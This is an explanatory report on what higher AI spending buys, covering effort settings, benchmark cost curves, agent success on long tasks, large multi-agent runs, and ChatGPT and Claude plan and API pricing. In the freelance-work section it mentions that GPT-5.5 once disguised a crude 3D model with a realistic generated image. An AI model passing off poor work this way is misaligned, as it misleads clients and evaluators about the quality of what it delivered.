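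Newer models don't always need more tokens to score higher. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher on the Intelligence Index than its predecessor with roughly the same number of tokens. Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 4 points higher than Fable 5 but used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. At the lower xhigh setting, it still beat Fable 5's best score by 3 points and cost 42 cents less per task, partly because Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text.

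### Why steep costs can look like steady progress

Charts of these results usually have a logarithmic cost axis, on which equal distances represent equal percentage increases in cost. The programmer Simon Willison described one from Artificial Analysis that ran from 2 cents to $3 per task. On that axis, 2 cents is as far from 20 cents as 30 cents is from $3, although the second increase is 15 times as large in dollars.

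A straight line on such a chart has the form:

score = a + b × log₁₀(cost)

Here b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in cost buys. Ord notes that the industry generally regards this as good scaling, even though steady gains in performance require exponential growth in tokens. For Opus 5.5 on version 5, b is about 23. If its curve were a straight line on the chart, each doubling of cost would buy about 7 points. The first and last doublings would look identical on the chart, although the first would add 98 cents per task and the last about $5.

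Measured gains can shrink even on a logarithmic axis, as Astra's do at the higher settings. Every score curve has to flatten eventually, because no score can go above 100%.

A logarithmic axis is still useful when prices differ by a factor of 150, because an ordinary axis squeezes all the cheap models into one corner. Wealth also differs by multiples rather than fixed amounts, so the logarithmic chart is a good guide to how many times richer a buyer must be to get a higher score. A person with 1,000 times as much to spend could pay for three tenfold increases, if the model could make use of them. But a buyer deciding whether the next point is worth its price needs the cost in dollars.

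### When more effort lowers the bill

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must explore to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six effort settings with two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. The costs below are for a full run of the test.

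| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max, although it scored twice as high with no reasoning as it did at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and running it at low effort cost less than running the Standard harness at max. Better software therefore improved results more than any increase in effort did.

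Max effort was also the cheapest setting with both harnesses, and with the Provider Adapter every increase in effort lowered the cost. A likely explanation is that a model that thinks harder about each move works out the rules sooner and needs fewer moves, each of which costs money. A poorer user who chose low effort to save money in these tests would have paid more for the same result or a worse one.

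The test also can't show whether harder games would separate the settings, because every setting passed almost everything. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and so lack the complexity of real work. On these games, Astra at max effort with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The human participants were not expensive either, at about $12.78 in session fees per game attempted, before bonuses.

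In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, a gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase. The result made test-time compute look like something mainly for the rich. The gain came from buying more computation for the same model, whereas in 2026 better software raised Astra's score at every effort setting and lowered the cost each time. ARC-AGI-1 consists of static puzzles rather than games, so the o3 scores aren't comparable with those on ARC-AGI-3.

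### What a few points are worth to a user

A one-point gain on the Artificial Analysis index can mean different improvements for users. The index is a weighted average of nine tests, so a model could gain a point by scoring one percentage point higher on each. It could also gain the point by answering 100 more questions correctly on HLE-Diamond, an exam of 1,000 difficult questions that makes up 10% of the index, or by completing about five more of the 70 research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, which makes up 15%. A user who does that kind of work would notice either of the last two gains, but other users might not.

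Direct comparisons of finished work are easier to interpret. In GDPval-AA, a panel of AI judges compares pairs of office documents and other professional work, and the results are converted to Elo ratings, as in chess. Claude Opus 5 scored 407 Elo points higher at its max setting than at its low setting, using about eight times as many tokens. By the standard Elo formula, the judges would prefer the work done at the max setting in about 91% of comparisons. That would be a large difference in quality for someone preparing an important report, as long as human readers share the judges' preferences.

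More reasoning also takes more time. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 took an average of 25.7 minutes per task at high effort and 36.2 minutes at max. A user in a hurry may prefer the lower setting even if price doesn't matter to them.

Two models with similar scores on an easy test can differ greatly on harder tasks. At launch, GPT-6 Astra performed about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from the index, because the best models had little left to gain on it, and added harder tests. Astra then led by 4 points. After further changes to the index, the gap between the same two models was 6 points by 9 September.

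When version 5 replaced version 4.3, the gap between low and max effort also widened, from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. On the easier tests, the models could already solve at low effort many of the tasks they could solve at max, so extra effort added less.

Small differences in error rate also matter more on long tasks. Suppose one assistant makes a mistake on 1% of steps and another on 2%, and any mistake ruins the result. They would succeed 99% and 98% of the time on a one-step task, but 37% and 13% of the time on a 100-step task. A person who asks short questions might see no reason to pay for the better assistant, while a company that delegates 100-step tasks would get nearly three times as many usable results from it.

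But the wide gaps on version 5 may also exaggerate what most people would gain. Benchmark designers want tests that separate the best models, so they drop tasks that every model can do. Many everyday requests, such as help with a recipe or an email, are tasks of that kind. The gap on hard tests is therefore a good guide mainly for people with hard problems.

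## What large budgets for agents buy

The cost of running an agent usually grows faster than the length of its task. Each step requires another call to the model, which processes the earlier steps again, and a longer chain of steps makes an error that ruins the result more likely. A large budget can pay for the extra steps and for new attempts after a failure, but new attempts help far more with some tasks than with others.

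### Why long tasks use up money

Claude Opus 5 averaged 76 turns per task at high effort and 103 at max on AA-Briefcase, the set of simulated business projects, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Turns rose by 36%, but the cost rose by 71%, from $10.41 to $17.79. Longer reasoning within each turn and rereading probably explain part of the difference.

Rereading is expensive because a model retains nothing between calls, so any earlier text it needs must be sent again. If each step of a task adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the model rereads the whole record every time, it rereads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200.

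Developers lower this cost by storing text the model has already processed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to store text and $1 per million to reread it, a tenth of the normal input price. If the model writes 250 of the 1,000 new tokens in each step, the 100-step task costs about $7.45 and the 200-step task about $24.90, so twice as many steps cost 3.3 times as much. Input prices double for any request above 272,000 tokens. A harness can condense the record to stay below that size, but doing so may remove a detail the agent needs later.

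Tokita reports in *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill* that OpenClaw, an open-source project, ran 100 coding agents at once and owed OpenAI about $1.3 million for a single month. The agents made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens, or about 79,000 tokens per request, at an average price of $2.16 per million tokens. This low average price suggests that most of the tokens were text the agents were rereading.

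### The half-life model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. A task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and the agent runs the same risk of failure for each further minute of human work that the task contains. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It makes success decline exponentially, as a radioactive substance does, and the time horizon is then the agent's half-life, h. For a task that takes a person t hours:

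success = 2^(−t/h)

A model with a two-hour half-life succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. It succeeds at 80% of tasks that take about 39 minutes, a third of its half-life, and reaches 99% only on tasks of less than two minutes.

A buyer with a perfect verifier can make up for some of this by trying again. Sixteen independent attempts at the eight-hour task give a 64% chance of at least one success, according to the formula for repeated tries. A model with twice the half-life has a 25% chance of success in one attempt and a 68% chance of at least one success in four. The table compares the two models on longer and shorter tasks.

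| Task length | Two-hour half-life: success in one try | Average tries per success | Four-hour half-life: success in one try | Average tries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 2 | 71% | 1.4 |
| 8 hours | 6% | 16 | 25% | 4 |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 256 | 6% | 16 |
| 40 hours | 0.0001% | about 1 million | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

A few extra tries with the weaker model do nearly as well as buying the better one on the two-hour task, but hardly anyone could afford enough tries for this to work on the 40-hour task.

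Reliable checks along the way greatly reduce the work an agent needs to do to succeed. With a check every two hours, the weaker agent finishes the eight-hour task after an average of 16 hours' worth of work, compared with 128 if each failed attempt runs to the end.

Checking can also cost more than the agents. If an engineer who earns $120 an hour needs an hour to examine each attempt, checking all sixteen costs $1,920, twice the $960 it would cost to have the same engineer do the task.

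### How the model holds up against newer data

Ord has since concluded that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate, as Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports. The change followed work by Hamilton, who fitted METR-style data with a more flexible curve:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

Ord's original model is the case κ = 1, and a lower κ means the success rate falls more slowly on long tasks. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. If κ is 0.7, the model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at 16% of eight-hour tasks instead of 6%, and the model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at 32% instead of 25%. The better model is then twice as likely to succeed in one try, compared with four times as likely under Ord's model.

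Ord took the new curve to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao shows that this doesn't follow, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's risk of failure is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the rest. It succeeds at 71% of one-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, that rate would imply 6% success on eight-hour tasks. The agent actually succeeds at 25% of them, because it still completes half of the easier ones. The combined curve therefore looks as if the risk falls during a task.

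These differences in difficulty also limit how much extra attempts can help, as they did on the mathematics benchmarks. When METR ran the same agent on the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites.

The 64% from sixteen tries is therefore probably too high. If the agent has a 50% chance of solving one in eight of the eight-hour tasks and no chance of solving the rest, its average success rate is still 6%, but sixteen tries at every task would solve only 12.5% of them.

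Length can also make each step harder. Zhao gave two open-weight reasoning models tasks in which a program could check every step, then asked for twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models became less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. Dividing a long job into short ones may therefore help even before anyone checks the pieces. Ord's formula is still a useful first estimate of how fast success falls, but it overestimates how much retries can recover.

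### What agents cost per hour of human work

METR's time horizons describe what a model can do when spending isn't limited. METR told Ord that it runs each model until its performance stops improving, and often well beyond that, so its total spending doesn't show how much money was needed to get the result. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord instead used a METR chart of performance against cost. For each model, he divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it.

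Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour on this chart, however long the task. Agents were cheapest at certain task lengths, where they cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Hourly costs rose steeply as tasks neared the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. GPT-5 also failed half the time on the two-hour tasks. Each model's curve eventually flattened, and spending more then barely increased the length of task it could handle.

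Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially. He noted that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high. Others dispute the trend. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, accepts that the cost of each use can be significant in the short run, but argues that the price of any fixed level of ability falls rapidly.

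Results from 2026 support that argument. Opus 5 matched Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index for less money, and at high effort it slightly outperformed Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase for less than half the cost. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries, which would also lower the cost.

### The largest runs

The best-documented very large run produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find a proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language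 with its own proof checker, and verify it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to disprove it, rather than running one attempt 10,000 times. It encouraged the groups to take different approaches and let agents within a group exchange messages. Staff then used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

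The effort began with several famous problems. OpenAI focused on Navier–Stokes after nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours settling a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had worked on similar problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI had taken its direction from their unpublished work, but OpenAI said it had not seen that work.

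The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. If the internal model were priced like GPT-6 Astra, at $50 per million output tokens, that output would cost $6.5 million. If the agents also reread 20 stored tokens for each one they wrote, at $1 per million, the total would be about $9 million. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, used the same output price to estimate a cost of $15 million for the 300 billion tokens spent on all the attempted problems. OpenAI's actual expense could be lower, because list prices include a margin, or higher, because the model was stronger than Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI's executives told reporters only that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars".

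The agents' output for the Euler result would have cost far less, around $40,000 at Astra's price, if they wrote at the same average rate as the 10,000. A university department or a wealthy amateur could pay that if the model were for sale.

Anthropic's search for new enzymes was easier to divide among agents. About 950 of them worked through DNA databases for 21 hours, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). One agent would have needed more than two years to work the same number of hours. The agents searched 1.9 billion protein clusters for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic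 says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

One of the leading candidates was an unknown family of enzymes whose genes lie beside long rows of repeated DNA. Claude noticed the repeats by reading the sequences directly. A conventional search could have missed them because it looks only for features that researchers have chosen in advance. The value of the find is uncertain, because the enzyme's function was still unknown when Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen researcher said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts.

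An agent's budget may cover more than tokens. When Anthropic had Claude design small proteins that attach to chosen targets, it allowed up to 12,500 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s within a 48-hour session, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Claude used the chips to run existing open-source programs for designing and folding proteins. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the full allowance would cost $37,500. A user with the same model but no such allowance could not have screened as many designs.

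### Hard problems solved cheaply

Some difficult results have needed far less organisation. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

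The model therefore made progress worth releasing on about 9% of the problems, without a team of agents for each. A single prompt can still trigger a lot of reasoning, so the figures don't show how much computation each result took. But they suggest that a strong enough model needs little of the coordination that OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes. Ordinary buyers could not repeat the work, however much they spent, while the model remained unreleased.

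They could, however, buy the model that Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested in *TheoPhysEval*. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, for less than $3 each on average. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of the model's answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors.

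If each calculation took a person eight hours, a success rate of 98% would imply a half-life of about 270 hours. That doesn't mean Astra could usually finish a seven-week project, because the problems were well defined and had definite final answers, which left out much of what makes long projects difficult. Spending thousands of dollars per problem on calculations like these would have bought almost nothing extra, since a few dollars already bought nearly every answer.

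### What agents achieve on paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

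By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort had completed 41.3% of projects acceptably, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A client who could choose only one agent would get acceptable work about twice as often from Fable 5.2. Astra failed about four in five of these projects, although it solved nearly all the physics calculations.

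The index doesn't show how much of such a lead comes from spending. In the earlier round, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5, because its tokens cost more, and $50 for the other models. It intended few projects to reach either limit, so the limits don't show the actual cost. The testers also didn't run one model at several budgets.

They did find one way of spending more money that generally improved the results. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out.

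Repeated attempts might also narrow the gap between models. By the formula for repeated attempts, a model with a 21% success rate would produce acceptable work on at most 38% of projects in two attempts and 51% in three, and someone would still have to pick out the acceptable result.

An automated judge can't yet reliably tell whether an agent's work is good enough. The Center for AI Safety built one that accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators accepted 8.3%, so at most 44% of the projects it accepted were good enough. GPT-5.5 once disguised a crude 3D model of a bathroom with a realistic picture from an image generator, and a judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice.

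The results also show that the half-life model does not apply to all work. Success on the index did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but failed at tasks a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. The kind of project is a better guide than its length to whether a buyer of freelance work should pay for an agent.

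### When more agents can replace a better model

Extra agents can replace a better model when the weaker model sometimes succeeds and a cheap check can find its successes. In the half-life table, the weaker model is the better buy for an eight-hour task only if each try costs less than a quarter of what the stronger model's does, and for a 16-hour task, less than a sixteenth. Real attempts tend to fail on the same tasks, so the weaker model would have to be cheaper still.

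Adding agents helps more when the task is to search a large collection. Each agent can take a different part of a database, so twice as many agents can cover twice as much, and one agent's mistake doesn't spoil the others' work. A buyer with a weaker model could search just as widely, but the model might miss an anomaly that a stronger one would notice.

Hard proofs lie somewhere in between. Lean can pick out a correct proof from any number of attempts, but some agent still has to find the idea. OpenAI launched its run after a sharp improvement in its internal model, and switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. Because the run combined many agents with a stronger model, its success doesn't show that a larger number of weaker agents would have found the proof.

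Human expertise can replace some of what a large budget buys. According to Willison, Buckmaster and Alpöge solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force after working for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mainly using the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. They didn't need 10,000 agents, but very few buyers could have guided the models as they did.

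## What subscriptions, metered prices and restricted programmes sell

A large budget can buy smarter AI assistance only if companies sell it. In 2026, AI companies charged most customers by the month or by the token, and reserved a few models for customers they had approved. A more expensive subscription can bring a stronger model, more reasoning per answer, more use, faster answers or priority at busy times. Only a stronger model and more reasoning make the assistant smarter, and above $100 a month subscribers pay mostly for the other benefits.

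### Where a higher price changes the model

The table shows ChatGPT's plans in November 2026, based on OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The Go and Plus prices come from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (January 2026). Work is the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks, such as drafting a report.

| Plan | US price per month | Model in ordinary chat | Highest reasoning level in chat | Main differences elsewhere |
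|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Think button, also Luna | |
| Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Think button, also Luna | More uploads and images |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | High | GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex |
| Pro 100 | $100 | GPT-6 Sol | Extra High, or GPT-6 Pro | More use, no five-hour limit |
| Pro 200 | $200 | GPT-6 Sol | Extra High, or GPT-6 Pro | Still more use |
| Pro 500 | $500 | GPT-6 Sol | Extra High, or GPT-6 Pro | Most use, Ultrafast mode |

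Chat quality improves at two prices. At $20, Sol replaces Luna and the subscriber can choose how long it reasons. At $100, the subscriber gets a higher reasoning level and GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra. The $500 subscription has the same chat models as the $100 one.

GPT-5.6 Luna is so cheap that OpenAI can offer free users unlimited text chats. At OpenAI's enterprise prices, a thousand 500-token answers cost 60 cents with Luna and $25 with Astra, excluding reasoning tokens.

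Access to the best chat model also became cheaper during the year. In January, only the $200 plan offered GPT-5.2 Pro, then OpenAI's most powerful model. By April, OpenAI had added a $100 plan with the same models as the $200 plan but a quarter of the Codex allowance, according to The Next Web (2026).

Plus subscribers can use Astra in Work and Codex, though GPT-6 Pro isn't available in their chat window. OpenAI estimates that Plus covers 5 to 45 Astra messages in five hours, compared with 350 to 3,000 for GPT-6 Luna. It also notes that Astra at low effort can do better than Sol at high effort. A $20 subscriber with one hard question a day may therefore get much of what a $100 subscriber gets, but not if they use only the chat window. Buying credits extends a subscriber's use of the models in their plan but doesn't unlock any others.

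Claude's plans follow a similar pattern. The next table uses Anthropic's comparison from late November 2026, with prices from its *What is the Pro plan?* and *What is the Max plan?*.

| Plan | US price per month | Strongest model | Weekly use | Priority at busy times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Sonnet | Limited | No |
| Pro | $20 | Opus (Fable at extra cost) | 1× | No |
| Max | $100 | Fable, for up to half the weekly limit | 5× | Yes |
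| Ultra | Above $100 | Fable, for up to half the weekly limit | 10× | Yes |

Free users get neither Opus nor Fable, Anthropic's two strongest model lines. Pro subscribers get Opus but must buy usage credits to run Fable. Ultra doubles Max's weekly allowance and removes the five-hour limit for verified accounts, but it doesn't add a better model.

How much Fable improves on Opus depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new Fable scores 69.9% on the programming test FrontierSWE, compared with 62.3% for Opus 5.5, and 73.4% against 64.4% on reading charts. On the simulated business projects of AA-Briefcase, Fable met more of the marking criteria (66.1% against 61.2%), but Opus had a slightly higher Elo rating (1800 against 1785), which means judges would prefer Opus's work about 52% of the time. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and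 office work, and a $20 subscriber can already use it, though for fewer hours than someone who pays more.

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* cites OpenAI figures of more than 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. Subscribers may also be moving to cheaper plans. In April 2026, OpenAI expected Plus to shrink from 44 million subscribers to 9 million within the year and the cheaper Go plan to grow from 3 million to 112 million, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI forecasts 80% drop in ChatGPT Plus as cheaper tier takes over* (2026), which credits the figures to The Information.

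If that happened, more than 90% of subscribers to those plans would be on Go, using the same chat model as free users. Commodity parity would then hold for nearly all ChatGPT users, and a small minority would be above it. But the forecast predates Astra, and demand for Astra was strong enough to disrupt OpenAI's sales.

### More hours and faster answers

A more expensive plan can buy a better model or just more time with the same one, as voice conversations show. In September 2026, OpenAI gave Go subscribers up to three hours a day with a smaller voice model and Plus subscribers three hours with the full one (OpenAI, 2026). The $100 plan raised the limit to 15 hours, and the $200 plan removed it. Only the step from Go to Plus improved the voice model, and few people could use more than 15 hours a day.

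Extra hours matter much more to people who run agents. In Work and Codex, one person can give several agents separate jobs, and they all draw on one allowance. A larger plan can also allow repeated attempts at one problem. The extra allowance could therefore be worth nothing to someone who asks for recipes and a great deal to a programmer with a good test suite.

The $500 plan mainly adds speed. In *OpenAI 推出每月 500 美元的 Pro 套餐*, written for the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reported that the plan's Ultrafast mode runs at up to eight times the speed of standard Astra. Ultrafast tasks use up the plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate, so someone who always used the mode would finish an eighth as much included work. Once the allowance is gone, the subscriber pays six times the usual credit price for Ultrafast tasks.

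Speed can improve answers when time is short. On the Artificial Analysis index, Astra scored much higher at max effort than at low, but took 19.2 minutes per task instead of 3.1. At eight times the speed, max effort would take about 2.4 minutes at best, since a faster model doesn't speed up slow websites or long software tests. A trader or a lawyer in the middle of a negotiation could then get the better answer sooner than an ordinary user gets the low-effort one. At six times the normal price, each task would cost about $37, compared with $1.42 for low effort at standard speed.

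For a user with no deadline, Ultrafast does not improve the quality of a single answer. When OpenAI launched the mode in September, the $500 plan was the only Pro tier that included it, but by November OpenAI had given $200 subscribers an Ultrafast version of the newer GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex.

Anthropic gives Max and Ultra subscribers priority at high-traffic times, but gives Pro subscribers none. Priority has value only when there isn't enough computation for everyone. After a popular launch, for example, Max and Ultra subscribers could get answers when Pro subscribers can't.

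### Why flat fees come with limits

People on flat-fee plans can type only so many prompts in a day, which limits the company's computing costs. Automated work has no such limit, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) explained after Anthropic put use of outside harnesses, such as OpenClaw, on a separate monthly credit.

A few heavy users can make a plan unprofitable. Suppose 95 of every 100 subscribers to a $200 plan use $100 of computation a month, and the other five run agents around the clock and use $5,000 each. The average cost is $345 per subscriber, so the company loses money even though it profits from 95 of them. If it caps each subscriber's use at $1,000 a month, the average cost falls to $145, and most subscribers never reach the cap.

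In a July 2025 announcement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic described a more extreme case in which one customer on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage". Anthropic introduced weekly limits that it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

After launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stopped selling new $200 subscriptions on 10 September 2026 because of what it called unprecedented demand, according to *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026). For almost three weeks, the $100 plan was the most expensive a new individual customer could buy. OpenAI reopened the $200 plan on 30 September with about half as much use as before, measured at the prices developers pay.

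OpenAI argued that cheaper models would make up for the cut. That was roughly true for subscribers who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol. The newer model costs half as much per token on OpenAI's enterprise rate card, so half the allowance buys the same number of tokens. The lower price did not help subscribers who wanted Astra, the model that had caused the rush.

Existing subscribers were due to lose half of their Work and Codex allowance at the end of October, according to *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026), a report from the event where OpenAI also launched the $500 plan. Until then, two people could pay the same $200 and get different allowances, because OpenAI reserved the old allowance for people who had held a subscription in the week before the announcement (*About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, an October version).

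Customers objected, and on 29 October OpenAI cancelled the cut. It said it was doubling the limits of all three Pro plans, according to McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. OpenAI's own guide shows that the allowances of Pro 100 and Pro 500 doubled, while Pro 200 only returned to its old level because the doubling applied to its reduced allowance. Plus stayed the same, so the gap in use between the $20 plan and the $100 plan doubled. OpenAI had not published the exact allowances, which makes it hard for a buyer to work out what each extra dollar adds.

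Anthropic limited access to a particular model as well as total use. It released Fable 5 on 9 June and included it in paid subscriptions for two weeks, planning to charge separately afterwards because it could not predict demand. In July it settled on a compromise, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Max subscribers could use half their allowance on Fable, but that allowance shrank by a third at the same time because a temporary bonus ended. Pro subscribers got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay developers' prices.

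The Decoder thought competition had probably stopped Anthropic from removing Fable from subscriptions altogether, since OpenAI was selling a model of similar ability, GPT-5.6 Sol, for a third of the price. Competition can therefore widen access even when computation is scarce. But when Anthropic had to choose which subscribers would keep Fable, it favoured those who paid $100 over those who paid $20.

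### Paying by the token

Companies also sell their models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's own software send requests. They charge for each token, with no monthly allowance to run out. When Anthropic was planning to withdraw Fable 5 from subscriptions, it offered the model in full to API customers from the first day, so they could still buy by the token despite the shortage that led it to ration subscribers.

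OpenAI's rate card for large companies gives the formula for such a bill:

cost = (new input × input price) + (stored input × stored price) + (output × output price)

Suppose a company asks Astra to find a fault in a large program. The agent reads 300,000 new tokens, rereads 5 million stored ones and writes 200,000. Suppose also that it rereads and writes three times as much at the highest effort.

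| Part of the bill | Price per million tokens | Medium effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $10 | $3 | $3 |
| Stored input | $1 | $5 | $15 |
| Output | $50 | $10 | $30 |
| Total | | $18 | $48 |
| Total in Ultrafast mode | Six times the above | $108 | $288 |

The price per token is the same at every effort level, but the bill rises with effort because the model uses more tokens. The same medium-effort job would cost $3.10 with GPT-6.1 Sol and 18 cents with GPT-6 Luna, if those models used as many tokens and could find the fault. OpenAI warns that a task can use up allowance or credits even when the agent makes a mistake or doesn't finish.

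Codex has a setting called Ultra that uses maximum reasoning and, in some cases, adds extra agents to work on the same task. The customer pays for the tokens that all the agents use. Buyers can therefore combine serial and parallel computation by choosing a menu option, without building a system of their own.

Some metered prices stay the same however much reasoning the user chooses. Business customers who pay for ChatGPT in credits spend 10 credits on a message to GPT-6 Sol at Medium, High or Extra High, and 50 on a message to GPT-6 Pro. Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens on one rate card and 1,250 credits on the other, so a credit is worth about 4 cents. A Sol message therefore costs about 40 cents at all three levels, and an employee with a hard question saves no money by choosing less reasoning. A GPT-6 Pro message costs about $2.

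Metered access gives anyone with a payment card the strongest models on general sale at their highest settings. A person of ordinary means could spend $48 on one important problem, such as a dispute with a landlord, without paying for a premium tier all year. A rich person could spend that much on every problem, so wealth affects how often someone can use the best settings more than whether they can use them at all. But the API is awkward for people who don't write software, and they may not know in advance which problem deserves the money.

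The larger subscriptions now include some metered access. Anthropic includes $100 of API credit a month with Max and $200 with Ultra, but none with Pro. For a Max subscriber who builds software and uses all the credit, it is worth as much as the subscription fee.

### Employers as buyers

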